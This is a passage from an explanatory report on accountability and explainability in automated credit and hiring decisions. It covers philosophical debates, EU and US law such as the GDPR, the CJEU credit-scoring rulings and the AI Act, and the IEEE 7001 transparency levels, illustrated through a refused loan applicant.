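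A bank does not have to settle this dispute. Bovens's definition requires an actor to be obliged to justify its conduct, and a law, contract or company policy can create that obligation before anything goes wrong, whether or not anyone would deserve blame. Kiener's view does point to a practical risk, because if five parties owe the courier an answer, each can refer her to the other four. One of them therefore has to be her first point of contact, and the bank is the natural choice because it made the decision and can reverse it.

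### The duty and the evidence sit in different places

Ana Jankov and Dominic Piernot (2026) observe in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* that the organisation that must explain a decision, here the bank, often lacks the evidence to do so. It is becoming clearer under EU law who has the duty, they write, but reconstructing the decision is harder. Companies that connect to an outside AI service often log its inputs and outputs but not the model version, the configuration, the thresholds or any later processing of the result. Meanwhile, the supplier may update or replace the model.

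Suppose the courier complains six months after her refusal. The bank finds her 30 inputs and the score of 0.23 in its log and submits the same inputs to the supplier's service, which now returns 0.19. Without a version number, the bank cannot tell whether the original score was a malfunction or the correct output of an older model. The supplier may know, but it has no obligation to the courier, and its contract lets it withhold the answer.

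The supplier lacks evidence too. It cannot see the bank's 0.20 cut-off, what the officer saw on the screen, or what the bank wrote to the applicant.

The bank therefore has to be a forum as well as an actor. It answers to the courier and the ombudsman, and the supplier must answer to the bank. Before signing, when its bargaining position is strongest, the bank could require the supplier to attach a version number to every score, keep old versions available, let the bank rerun past cases, and answer questions about complaints within a fixed time. A small lender facing a dominant supplier may have little leverage even then, which is one reason for the law to impose these duties.

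### From accountability to explainability

Once the actor and the forum are settled, the next question is what kind of account the forum needs. Many frameworks assume that it needs an explanation of the model. The usual argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A forum can hold someone accountable for a decision only if it learns the reasons for that decision.
2. When a model makes or shapes a decision, the reasons lie in the model.
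3. Therefore the model must be explainable.

Both premises have critics. Kiener himself warns that answerability is not the same as explainability. The lorry driver in his example may fulfil his duty by saying that he did his best and failed for reasons beyond his control, or sometimes just by apologising.

### Does accountability require reasons?

The philosopher Alex John London challenged the first premise with examples from medicine. In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), he pointed out that doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and that how lithium stabilises mood is still uncertain. Doctors justified these treatments by showing that they worked. London argues that for medical AI, careful testing of accuracy can matter more than explaining how the system reaches its results.

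This is persuasive when a regulator is deciding whether to allow a system, but less so when one person is disputing one decision. Suppose the bank's tests show that about 23 per cent of applicants with a score of 0.23 go on to default. That figure could be accurate even if the courier's own score is wrong, because it describes a group and she is disputing an entry in her file. A doctor can also watch how a patient responds to lithium and stop the treatment, but a bank that refuses a loan never finds out whether the applicant would have repaid it.

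Scott Robbins, in *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch* (2019), argues that the need for reasons depends on the decision, not on whether a person or a machine makes it. Nobody needs reasons from a machine that sorts letters by postcode, but people refused a loan or sentenced to prison are owed them either way. The catch, he argues, is that people can judge whether a model's reasons are acceptable only if they already know which considerations ought to count. If they know that, they could write those considerations into an ordinary program and would not need machine learning.

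The first half of Robbins's argument seems right, and it gives organisations a useful way to sort their systems. His catch is less convincing, because a bank may know that unpaid debts and years in business are legitimate considerations without knowing how much weight to give each. It can learn the weights from data and still produce a scorecard that an officer can read.

In *Against Interpretability* (2020), Maya Krishnan objects that people rarely want interpretability for its own sake. They want to detect discrimination, find errors or justify their trust, and there may be more direct ways to do each. A regulator can look for discrimination by comparing refusal rates and repayment records across groups. The courier could find the error if the bank sent her the 30 inputs it used, because she would recognise the €900 debt at once.

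That solution depends on having few enough inputs to check. Nobody could check 3,000 of them, so an applicant would need to know which ones had mattered. The explanation would then help the applicant find the inputs worth checking, and Krishnan's point becomes a question about which method does that best.

Kate Vredenburgh's *The Right to Explanation* (2022) gives the strongest defence of the first premise. It grounds the right in what she calls informed self-advocacy, people's ability to represent their own interests to institutions that hold power over them. People need to know the rules in advance so that they can plan, and how an institution applied them so that they can object. A courier who knew that lenders count old debts might have checked her credit file before applying. This is a reason to tell her more than the error rate, even if the model is excellent. She needs to know the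 rule and the fact that decided her case, but it does not follow that she needs to understand a neural network.

### Do the reasons lie in the model?

John Zerilli and colleagues, in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019), ask whether people hold machines to a double standard. People accept a judge's explanation of a decision in terms of her beliefs and aims, without a description of her neurons, although such explanations can be incomplete or self-serving. Zerilli and colleagues think that machines should have to provide roughly the same kind of explanation, and that a demand for a full account of their inner workings sets a standard no human could meet.

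It is still reasonable to hold automated decisions to a somewhat higher standard than human ones. One model may decide thousands of applications, so it can repeat a single mistake thousands of times. Some questions about a decision are also much easier to answer when software made it. A loan officer cannot forget the courier's debt and judge her application afresh, but the bank can change the debt entry and run the model again in a second.

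The second premise has a simpler weakness. Several of the reasons for a decision are never in the model. The supplier's network estimated the courier's chance of default at 0.23. The credit committee decided that 0.20 was too risky, the bank chose a model trained on other lenders' customers, and the officer chose not to ask questions. An ombudsman might reasonably care most about these human decisions, and the bank can explain them without examining the network's internals.

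Joshua Kroll and colleagues, in *Accountable Algorithms* (2017), propose verifying the procedure. They argue that publishing source code is neither necessary nor sufficient for accountability, and that cryptography can provide assurance even if the rules stay secret. Applied to lending, their method would work as follows:

1. Before it makes any decisions, the bank publishes a cryptographic commitment to its model and cut-off. This is a string of characters that reveals nothing about them but that the bank cannot later match to a different model.
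2. It makes a similar commitment to each applicant's inputs.
3. With each decision, it supplies a zero-knowledge proof, which is a mathematical demonstration that the committed model gives this result for these inputs, without revealing either.
4. If there is a dispute, a court or regulator can order the bank to open the commitments and can inspect what is inside.

The method would catch a bank that quietly applied a stricter cut-off to some applicants, and it would weaken the claim that trade secrets make oversight impossible. But the bank's decision to refuse the courier would pass every check, because the bank applied its usual model to the file it had. The proof would help her only if the bank also opened the commitment to her own inputs. She could then see the false entry and be sure the model had used it.

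These objections narrow the original argument's conclusion. Some decisions call for reasons that depend on what the model did with the inputs. For those decisions, somebody must be able to explain the model well enough to answer the forum's question.

### The person who signs off

Kevin Baum and colleagues argue in *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2022) that explanations matter most to the person who acts on a system's recommendation. To close a responsibility gap, an organisation often needs a human who is directly responsible for each decision. That person can be responsible only if they know enough about what they are doing, which Baum and colleagues think requires access to the reasons for the recommendation.

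They concentrate on cases in which the human and the machine disagree. If the loan officer thinks the courier is a good risk but the model's score indicates otherwise, the officer can't tell from the score alone whether it reflects something important or is wrong. If the screen showed that an unpaid debt of €900 had raised the score above the limit, the officer could telephone the courier and ask about it. This is the best case for the original argument, because the officer needs a fact about the model's behaviour that the application form does not supply.

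Interviews with physicians suggest that people in this position want more than an account of the algorithm. Mansi and Riedl (2025), in *Understanding the Impact of Physicians' Legal Considerations on XAI Systems*, showed ten physicians a mock-up of a system that recommended drug doses. One panel was labelled as the explanation, but the physicians also drew on the patient's record, clinical references and colleagues' notes. All ten worried that they or others would rely too heavily on the system. Most said they would disregard it if its recommendation differed from their own judgement, partly because following it might expose them to more liability.

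Some of the ten people interviewed were unsure what would happen to the records, and one feared that a lawyer might later ask why a doctor had rejected a recommendation. The group is too small to show how common these worries are. Most were still in training, and none was using a real system. But the interviews suggest that users can see an on-screen explanation as future evidence against them.

Gabriel Lima and colleagues, in *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms* (2022), argue that a system that explains itself may seem like an agent that deserves blame, which draws attention away from its developers. Explanations can also make users, and even the people a system judges, appear to have control they lack. If the bank tells the courier that paying off her credit card would have lowered her score, the refusal may look like her own fault. Lima and colleagues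 warn that designers could exploit this to escape responsibility, and they favour binding regulation to prevent it.

Their argument is conceptual and does not establish how often blame shifts in this way, but it fits Elish's cases well. If the loan officer were given an explanation without the time, authority or information to act on it, the officer would be easier to blame and the courier would be no better off. If the bank shows its officers the reasons for a score, it should also let them pause a case, request documents and override the score without penalty.

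### Transparency as answerability

Brännström and colleagues offer a way to find out which of a forum's questions a system can answer. They draw the whole decision process, including its human parts, as a network. Each point is a piece of information, such as an application or a score, and each link is a step that turns one piece into another.

A question is then a set of possible answers, and the system settles it if what is known about the network fits exactly one of them. In the recruitment tool they assessed, the question "Is the CV used in scoring?" has two possible answers. No path leads from the CV to the score, so the answer is no. The question "Is scoring automatic?" is harder. The tool had three automatic scoring methods and also sent a minority of candidates to human evaluators, so only a record of a particular candidate's case, not the diagram alone, could show how that person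 was scored.

Each role consists of the questions its holder legitimately needs answered, what the holder knows about how the process works, and what the holder can see of actual cases. Brännström and colleagues compare the knowledge of the process to a manual and the view of cases to a wall of live gauges. A system is transparent to a role if someone in that role can answer all their questions about structure from the manual and all their questions about particular cases from the gauges.

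Under this method, people may not treat a partial view as an explanation if they know that something hidden could have determined the result. For example, a recruiter who can see six factors that feed into a score, but knows that a hidden seventh path might override them, may not treat the six as the explanation. Many of the explanations organisations give customers would fail this test.

### The municipal recruitment case

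The municipality had not yet adopted the tool, so the researchers could compare several ways of using it. They interviewed recruiters, hiring managers, technical staff and the provider for more than ten hours in total, and studied both organisations' documents. In the existing process for senior posts, a recruiter and a hiring manager each scored every CV and then met to choose a shortlist. Tests, interviews and reference checks followed. The tool would instead interview candidates by chat, score their answers and rank them.

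Brännström and colleagues considered three arrangements. In the first, the tool would only collect applications and remove people who lacked a mandatory qualification. In the second, its ranking would replace the separate human scores, and the selection meeting would discuss the ranked list. In the third, there would be no meeting. Only candidates above a cut-off would go on to tests and interviews, and no human would look at the rest.

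The table gives the researchers' verdicts on four of the 24 questions they examined. The last column concerns the candidates below the cut-off.

| Question | Before the tool | Tool filters only | Tool ranks for a meeting | Tool applies a cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate: How did the criteria affect my outcome? | Yes, through another role | Yes, through another role | Partly, through another role | Partly, through another role |
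| Recruiter: Does this candidate meet the criteria? | Yes | Yes | Partly | No |
| Hiring manager: Can I take responsibility for this decision? | Yes | Yes | In principle, but only partly from case records | No |
| Appeals assessor: Did staff follow the procedure? | No | No | Partly | Partly |

The software is identical in all three arrangements, so its properties cannot explain the differences between them. If a provider certified the tool as transparent, the municipality would learn little from this about whether its hiring managers could answer for their decisions.

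The bottom row shows the opposite pattern. The old selection meetings left little record beyond personal notes and rough scores, so an appeals assessor could not check whether staff had followed the procedure. Replacing part of that process with software that keeps records made this easier to check.

Two defects accounted for many of the poor verdicts: there were no records of informal meetings, and the tool did not show which candidates human evaluators had scored. The second defect mattered because the software scored each answer separately, while human evaluators let earlier answers influence how they scored later ones. Two candidates could therefore receive the same total for different reasons without the recruiter knowing.

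The researchers imagine an appeal by a candidate who gave hostile answers to two questions and competent answers to the next sixteen, but received low scores for all eighteen. The assessor could see that something was odd, but could not find out why without knowing who or what had scored the answers.

After the assessment, the municipality introduced new routines for recording informal decisions and required the provider to disclose which candidates humans had scored. Neither remedy involved explaining a language model, and an assessment of the model alone would have missed both problems.

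The researchers reached the verdicts by their own judgment and did not test whether candidates or assessors could answer the questions in practice. Brännström also co-owns the auditing firm that the municipality paid for the assessment. By design, the method does not test whether people would understand the answers, and someone else must decide which questions are legitimate. A bank that left "Is my file correct?" off the courier's list would therefore get an overly favorable result.

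### Applying the test to the loan

The courier might first ask whether old debts count against applicants. The bank can answer this from the supplier's list of inputs, without looking at her case. If she then asks whether this debt decided the matter, the bank needs her file as it stood that day, the cut-off, and access to the same version of the model. It can then remove the debt, run the model again and compare the result, 0.18, with the cut-off. It can do this without seeing any of the network's 13,301 numbers.

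Analyzing the model cannot show whether the debt was really unpaid. That information has to come from outside the model, and the bank's process gives the courier no way to submit it, since the online form has no field for a receipt. The loan officer could reverse the decision but has no way to learn of a reason to do so. By the standard of Brännström and colleagues, the process would fail the courier even if the bank replaced the neural network with a perfectly readable scorecard.

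The easiest fix is for the bank to send every refused applicant the inputs it used, accept corrections backed by evidence, rerun the same model, and have an officer review the new result. This would answer most of what the courier wants to know. A regulator might also ask why the model treats short trading histories as risky, and whether that unfairly disadvantages some groups. Answering that would require studying how the model behaves across many applicants, which the bank could do only with the supplier's help.

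## Finding the duties that are already law

Ethics frameworks are not binding, but several laws already require an explanation for a refusal like the courier's. These laws specify who must explain, who can demand the explanation, and what penalties apply, details that the principles documents mostly left open. They are less clear about how good the explanation must be.

### The GDPR's rules on automated decisions

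The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has applied since 2018. Most of its duties fall on the "controller", the organisation that decides why and how to use someone's personal data. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and affect them legally or in a similarly significant way. A controller may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. If the controller relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

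Under Article 15(1)(h), people can ask whether a controller makes such decisions about them and get "meaningful information about the logic involved". A right to "an explanation of the decision" appears only in the GDPR's preamble, which is not binding by itself. Lawyers therefore argued for years over whether people could demand the reasons for their own result or only a general description of the system. The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) settled much of this dispute in two cases about credit scores.

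### When a score counts as a decision

The CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) is better known as SCHUFA, after the German credit agency involved. A lender refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. She asked the agency for the data it held on her and asked it to erase entries she believed were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but refused to disclose the factors or their weights, citing trade secrecy. It also said that its clients made the lending decisions.

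If that defence had succeeded, SCHUFA would not have owed OQ an explanation, and the lender could not have given her one, because lenders generally don't know how an agency calculates its scores. The CJEU held that producing the score is itself an automated decision when the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court had found that a low score led to a refusal in almost all cases. Scoring of this kind is therefore unlawful unless one of Article 22's exceptions applies, and the German court had to decide whether one did.

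The courier's bank might argue that Article 22 does not cover her case because a loan officer confirmed the refusal. But the officer saw only a score and a recommendation. If the bank's records show that officers confirm nearly every refusal, the courier could argue that the score was the real decision. She might not win, because SCHUFA concerned an outside agency's score and she is challenging a model the bank uses on its own applicants. The bank's best defence would be evidence that its officers regularly ask for documents and overrule the model.

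### What the explanation must contain

In the CJEU case *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone operator refused CK a contract costing €10 a month because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had automatically assessed her as a poor risk. The agency told her it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". It also gave her a score that suggested very good credit, which did not fit the refusal.

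An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that the agency had not explained enough. The agency added nothing, and CK went to another court to enforce the ruling. That court appointed an expert, who thought the agency should disclose her data, its mathematical formula, the value it gave her on each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted a list of scores the agency had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that CK could check the answer.

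The CJEU set a different standard, under which the controller must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data in a concise and intelligible form. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step does not meet this standard, because few people could use either to challenge a decision. The controller must give an explanation even if the system is complex. The court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), specifies that people must be able to understand both which data the controller used and how it used them, so a list of inputs alone would not be enough.

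The court suggested that it might be enough to tell CK how much her result would have changed if her data had been different. This is a counterfactual explanation, which the courier's bank could give in one sentence about the unpaid debt.

The important words in the ruling for an engineer are "actually applied", because they exclude an explanation that is easy to follow but wrong about what the system did. However, the court set no test of accuracy and did not adopt the expert's proposal for letting CK verify the answer herself, so she would have to trust the agency or persuade an authority to check.

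The CJEU also distinguished the right to an explanation from the right to check one's data, and based the latter on the general right of access in Article 15. The right to check her data is more useful to the courier because it applies whether a person or a model made the decision, so she does not need to win the argument about the loan officer. Once she spots the settled debt in her copy of the data, she can demand a correction.

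### Who weighs trade secrets

Dun & Bradstreet had argued that trade secrecy allowed it to withhold anything further, and an Austrian statute generally denied access to data where disclosure would compromise a trade secret. The CJEU ruled that the GDPR does not permit such a blanket exclusion. A company that believes an explanation would reveal a secret must show the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides case by case how much the applicant may see and may still withhold the formula.

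In the courier's case, the bank has promised to keep the supplier's secret, but that promise does not cancel the bank's duties to her. The bank's contract with the supplier therefore also needs to let the bank pass information to authorities. Data protection authorities can demand information directly from a "processor", a company that handles personal data on a controller's behalf. The supplier is probably a processor if it only calculates scores for the bank.

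The conflict may be smaller than it looks, because correcting the debt entry and rerunning the model reveals none of the model's weights. Secrecy would be a bigger obstacle if she asked why the model penalises short trading histories.

### The AI Act's layers

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates AI systems somewhat as other laws regulate products. It classes certain uses as high-risk, including systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness, and gives different information to different readers:

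- **Authorities:** Article 11 requires the provider to prepare technical documentation before it puts the system on the market. Annex IV lists the contents, which include the system's general logic, the main design choices and the reasons for them, the origin of the training data, and test results.
- **Deployers:** Article 13 requires a system transparent enough for its deployer to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The provider must supply instructions covering matters such as accuracy and known limitations.
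- **Overseers:** Article 14 requires a design that lets people understand the system's limits, guard against relying on it too much, and override it.
- **Affected people:** Article 86 lets them obtain from the deployer "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision.

For the courier's loan, the first three duties fall mainly on the supplier. It should record in its documentation that it trained the model on other lenders' customers, and warn the bank in its instructions if the model is less reliable for self-employed people. The courier has no general right to read either document. The bank must choose people with the competence, training and authority to oversee the model, and must answer her request for an explanation under Article 86.

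Article 86 covers some decisions that the GDPR's rules on automation may not cover. It applies even if a human made the final decision, as long as the deployer based that decision on the system's output, so the loan officer's signature would not defeat the applicant's claim. The decision must also have a legal or similarly significant effect that the applicant considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights.

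The wording is more specific than the principles because it assigns each task to a particular organisation. But engineers still have no measurable threshold for "appropriately" or "meaningful". Technical standards are supposed to supply more detail, and a provider that follows an official harmonised standard is presumed to comply. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, only one such standard for high-risk systems had appeared, on quality management.

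### Which dates apply

The late standards were one reason for postponing the high-risk rules. The European Commission proposed the delay in November 2025, and the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, made it law. The regulation took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the original duties were due to start.

| Date | What starts to apply |
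|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The AI Act's first bans on particular practices |
| 2 August 2026 | The Act in general, including Article 86 |
| 2 December 2027 | Articles 11, 13 and 14 for credit scoring and the other high-risk uses in Annex III |
| 2 August 2028 | The same articles for high-risk AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I |

The text leaves unclear whether a credit applicant can use the right in Article 86 before December 2027. The amendment did not postpone the article, but the rules that classify a credit model as high-risk do not apply until that date. A bank could argue that no credit model is legally high-risk before then, so nobody can use the right. An applicant could reply that Article 86 refers to systems listed in Annex III, and that legislators would have postponed the article if they had wanted to.

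An exemption for older systems may matter more. If a high-risk system is already on the market or in use when the rules start, the Act applies to the companies behind it only if they later change its design significantly. According to the preamble, the relevant date is when the first unit went on the market or into use, so a supplier could keep selling an unchanged model to new customers. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if unchanged.

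The courier's bank already uses its model, so the Act's high-risk duties might never apply to it. The exemption also gives the supplier a reason to leave an old design unchanged. Credit models need regular retraining as the economy changes, but it is unclear whether retraining on new data would count as a significant change in design.

### The Consumer Credit Directive

Article 18 of the EU's revised Consumer Credit Directive, which has applied since 20 November 2026, deals specifically with lending. When a lender's assessment involves automated processing of personal data, the consumer can request a clear explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the processing and its effect on the decision. The consumer can also express their view and ask the lender to review the decision. Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, notes that the threshold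 for these rights is much lower than the GDPR's, since automation need only be "involved". Because the rule is in a directive, consumers rely on the national laws that implement it.

The courier probably cannot use the directive, because it protects people who borrow for purposes outside their trade or profession, and she wants a van for work. If she had borrowed the same €12,000 for a kitchen, she could have demanded an explanation and a review without arguing about what the loan officer did.

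This also affects her rights under the AI Act. Article 86 applies only to the extent that other EU law does not already provide the right, and Górski concludes that it doesn't cover credit scoring. That seems too broad, because if the directive excludes business borrowers, Article 86 could still give a sole trader the right.

### Who owes the courier what

| Who must act | What they must do | Legal basis and limits |
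|---|---|---|
| Bank | Give her a copy of the personal data it used and correct errors | GDPR; applies now, however the bank decided |
| Bank | Explain how it used her data, and let her contest the result before a person | GDPR; applies now, if the decision counts as solely automated |
| Bank | Explain the model's role and the main elements of the decision | AI Act, Article 86; uncertain before December 2027 and for older systems |
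| Supplier | Document the model, instruct the bank and design for oversight | AI Act; from 2 December 2027, unless the older-system exemption applies |
| Credit bureau | Correct the settled debt in its own records | GDPR; applies now |

Her best first step is to ask the bank for her data and an explanation in the same letter. Under the GDPR, the bank normally has one month to reply. If it refuses, she can complain to the data protection authority or go to court, and the bank may face a fine or have to compensate her. Enforcement can be slow. CK was still seeking her explanation more than five years after the Austrian court ruled in her favour.

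### Reasons for refusal in the United States

American lenders had to give reasons for refusing credit long before they used machine learning. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, entitle applicants to the specific principal reasons for a refusal, whether a person or a model decided. A lender can't just say that the applicant fell short of its internal standards or failed to reach a qualifying score. The courier's letter, which says only that she does not meet the bank's lending criteria, would be inadequate. Regulation B also covers small businesses, although a lender may give them the reasons only on request.

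The official commentary on the rule says that the reasons a lender gives must be factors it actually scored, and that it may not leave out a principal one. One accepted method is to find the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average for people who only just passed. This is easy with a scorecard that awards points for each factor, but a neural network doesn't award points this way, so the lender needs another way to identify the reasons.

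The lender still need not explain in the notice how or why a factor counted against someone, so it might write only "unpaid debt." The courier would at least know what to check. If the lender relied on a credit report, a separate law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, also requires it to name the agency that supplied the report and tell the applicant about the right to get a free copy and dispute errors.

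In 2022 and 2023 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator, published guidance on applying these duties to algorithms. The CFPB said that a lender could not blame a complex model for failing to give specific reasons, or tick the nearest reason on a sample form if the real one was different. In May 2025 it withdrew this guidance along with dozens of other documents. Lenders lost a clear official statement of how the CFPB read the rule, and may have inferred that enforcement would be less eager. The Act, Regulation B and its commentary remained in force, so an opaque model still does not excuse a lender from giving reasons.

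Colorado has legislated beyond credit. Its 2024 AI law would have required reasons for adverse decisions in areas such as lending, employment and housing. The state postponed that law, then replaced it in 2026 with a narrower statute on automated decisions that takes effect on 1 January 2027. The new statute keeps a duty to inform people after an adverse decision, and lets them correct wrong data and seek human review. The courier would benefit more from correction and review than from a longer list of reasons.

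### Górski's case for justification

A lender could meet a duty to explain a rejection without helping the applicant understand it. Górski calls this a "regulatory fiction". He argues that developers created most explanation methods for their own use, to find faults and improve models. In his example, an applicant who is told that age contributed 40 per cent to a rejection still does not know whether the rejection was proper or what they can do about it. He also cites studies, some his own, in which lawyers saw text with the parts that had most influenced a model highlighted, and were unsure how to interpret it.

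Górski wants lenders to justify their decisions instead. He distinguishes how someone reaches a conclusion from the reasons they offer for it. A judge may be swayed by intuition but must justify the verdict with facts and law, and a judge who consults an expert cannot simply write that the expert decided. By the same logic, a bank that refuses an applicant should set out the facts, the legal and contractual rules that apply, and the reasoning that connects them to the refusal, rather than attribute the decision to a score.

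A persuasive justification may not give the real reason for a decision. The courier's bank could write a sensible letter about her short trading history even though the debt was the deciding factor. Górski suggests that language models could eventually draft justifications, with logical rules to limit their errors, but more fluent letters would make a false reason harder to spot. The bank would still need a faithful technical explanation to know which reasons it could honestly give. Górski partly accepts this, since he would let staff use technical tools and translate the results for the customer.

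He also underestimates how much the law has changed. He discusses SCHUFA but not *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, in which the CJEU had already rejected raw formulas and required an explanation that people could use to contest a decision. His evidence from lawyers reading highlighted text is a poor guide to how a loan applicant would respond to a plain counterfactual. An explanation that one unpaid debt made the difference is technical, and the courier could act on it immediately.

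His argument is strongest on whether the bank was entitled to count the debt, which no analysis of the model can answer. German law, quoted in the CJEU's SCHUFA judgment, lets lenders use a credit agency's score that reflects an unpaid debt only under certain conditions, such as when a court has confirmed the debt or the debtor has left it uncontested after two written reminders and a warning that it could affect their score. The German court doubted that this provision was compatible with the GDPR, but the provision still illustrates the point. Checking whether the debt should have counted would require the paperwork behind it, because rerunning the model would show only that the debt raised the courier's score.

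## Writing requirements that can be tested

An engineer cannot run a test for whether an explanation was "meaningful", although a court can rule on it. To make the principle testable, somebody has to decide who receives which information, by when, and what an inspector would check.

The courier's bank might start from the principle that people should be able to understand decisions that affect them. From this it could derive a requirement that, within one working day of a refusal, the applicant receives a letter giving her score, the cut-off, the inputs the model used, and any input whose correction alone would have reversed the decision. An inspector could pull fifty refusals and count the letters that lack any of these items. Two inspectors would get the same count, but they would probably disagree about how many letters are "clear". The requirement is narrower than the principle, because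 a letter full of legal jargon could still meet it.

*Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (2026) describes this translation as the job of technical standards. A transparency requirement should produce user notices, system cards and logs with specific fields and a controlled vocabulary, so that people can compare systems. EU legislators also expected standards to supply the detail, but this delegation can be circular. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026) points out that the AI Act leaves the contents of a system's logs to a future standard, while the European Commission's 32-word request for that standard only refers back to the Act. The European standards bodies have since drafted a standard on logging, and its public enquiry ran until 20 August 2026.

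### IEEE 7001

The IEEE's *Transparency of Autonomous Systems* (2021), usually called IEEE 7001, sets "testable levels of transparency" for systems that make decisions in response to data, including those a person oversees. One of its examples of failure is a credit scoring system that wrongly causes a rejection, so the bank's model falls within its scope even though a loan officer confirms each refusal. The standard defines what a system must include but does not advise designers on how to build it.

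The draft that Winfield and colleagues described defined transparency as passing on information that was honest, relevant to the causes of a decision, and in a form meaningful to the recipient. *Mind The Gap* (Schor, Norval and colleagues, 2024) gives later wording, from the August 2021 draft, and reports that the parts it relied on did not change significantly on publication. This wording replaces "honest" with "truthful" and warns against information that is technically true but framed misleadingly. The bank would fail this definition if it told the courier, truthfully, that short trading histories count against applicants when the debt had decided her case.

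The standard sets separate requirements for much the same five groups as *Ethically Aligned Design*: users, certifiers, investigators, legal experts and the public. The IEEE Standards Association's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy* describes the legal experts as advisers in litigation or administrative cases, while the draft called them "lawyers and expert witnesses". The newer description more clearly includes someone who advises a financial ombudsman.

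"Users" covers people who interact with a system briefly as well as those who do so every day. In one of the standard's worked examples, the users are a lender's loan applicants. The courier is therefore a user of the bank's model, although she never operates it. The loan officer, who sees the model's scores all day, is also a user but needs quite different information.

### The ladders

Each group has its own scale from level 0 (little or no transparency) to level 5. Each level describes a property that an assessor can judge to be present or absent. The working group set level 1 at what well-designed systems already offered or could easily add, and made the higher levels more demanding. It chose five steps as a compromise, to give as much detail as possible while keeping the levels distinct enough for an assessor to tell apart.

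The table gives both versions of the users' ladder. Winfield and colleagues printed a shortened version for robots, which explains some of the difference in wording.

| Level | Users, in the earlier draft for robots | Users, in the later wording |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | Little or no transparency |
| 1 | A manual on how the robot behaves in different circumstances | Accessible information, with scenarios and general principles of operation |
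| 2 | The manual as an interactive visualisation or simulation | Interactive training material |
| 3 | A function that answers "why did you just do that?" | A brief, immediate explanation of the latest activity |
| 4 | A function that answers "what would you do if … ?" | A brief, immediate explanation of what the system does in a given situation |
| 5 | Not defined | A continuous explanation that adapts to the user's needs and context |

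In the draft, the investigators' levels are cumulative but the users' levels are not, so a designer can provide level 3 to users without level 2. The table below gives the draft's wording for the investigators' levels, again for robots, and its last column suggests an equivalent for the bank.

| Level | Accident investigators | Equivalent for a loan decision |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | Nothing |
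| 1 | A device that records the robot's surroundings before and during an accident | A copy of what the officer saw on the screen |
| 2 | A time-stamped log of sensor inputs, user commands and the robot's actions | The 30 inputs, the officer's actions and the score |
| 3 | The same log in an open or industry-standard format, plus high-level decisions | The cut-off and the refusal as well |
| 4 | The reasons for those decisions as well | Which inputs tipped the score, and why the officer confirmed the refusal |
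| 5 | Tools that help investigators visualise the log | A viewer that replays the case |

Because the levels are cumulative, a robot that logs every reason for its actions stays at level 2 if it uses its maker's own format, since level 3 requires a recognised one. When Winfield and colleagues wrote, no recognised format existed for robots in general.

The paper covers the other three ladders more briefly. For the public, a system must first identify itself as a machine, then disclose what data it collects. For certifiers, the maker first provides documents showing that it built the system correctly and that the system suits its purpose. Level 3 adds a simulation, and higher levels may require source code, the origin of the training data, and everything else a certifier needs to repeat the tests. For lawyers and expert witnesses, the requirements progress from certified quality management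 to an ethical risk assessment, then ethical governance, and finally complete audit trails.

### A toy and a vacuum cleaner

Companies can use the ladders in two ways. A System Transparency Assessment records the levels an existing product reaches, and a System Transparency Specification sets out, before development begins, the levels a new product must reach. Winfield and colleagues illustrate each with an invented product.

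RoboTED is an internet-connected teddy bear with cameras for eyes, a chatbot that runs on remote servers, and motorised limbs. Its inventors first assessed its ethical risks under the British standard BS 8611. According to Robohub's *RoboTed a case study in ethical risk assessment*, that standard counts damage to people's mental well-being, society or the environment as ethical harm. The inventors worried that a child might become addicted to the bear or believe that it cared about them. They also noticed that the bear kept no record of events, so nobody could investigate an accident, and they recommended adding a recorder. The transparency assessment assumes that the manufacturer added one.

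The vacuum cleaner comes from a fictional company, nextVac, which makes household models and wants to sell to hospitals and care homes. Its staff visit these places and talk to cleaners, managers and healthcare workers. They then write the transparency specification, draft a design, assess its ethical risks, and repeat the process until the design is feasible and meets the customers' needs.

| Group | RoboTED, as assessed | Vacuum cleaner, as specified |
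|---|---|---|
| Users | 1 and 2: a manual for parents that covers the risks, and an interactive online guide | 1 and 2: a manual on use and maintenance, and an interactive online guide |
| Public | 1: the bear announces that it is a robot when it wakes | 1 and 2: lights and sounds show what it is doing, and the maker publishes what data it stores |
| Certifiers | 2: a toy safety certificate, and a description of the system and its validation | 3: similar evidence, plus a simulation |
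| Investigators | 2: a time-stamped log | 3: a log that also records high-level decisions |
| Lawyers and expert witnesses | 2: an ethical risk assessment they can read | 4: quality certification, risk assessment, ethical governance and complete audit trails |

The specification is most useful where nextVac explains why it doesn't require more transparency. It says users don't need "why" and "what if" functions because the cleaner has only a few behaviours and signals them with lights and sounds. It says investigators don't need a log of the reasons for the cleaner's actions because it has few behaviours and does not learn. An outsider can check these claims, which may stop being true if the product changes. For example, if nextVac later fitted a navigation system that learned each building's layout, it would have to reconsider the transparency level it set for investigators.

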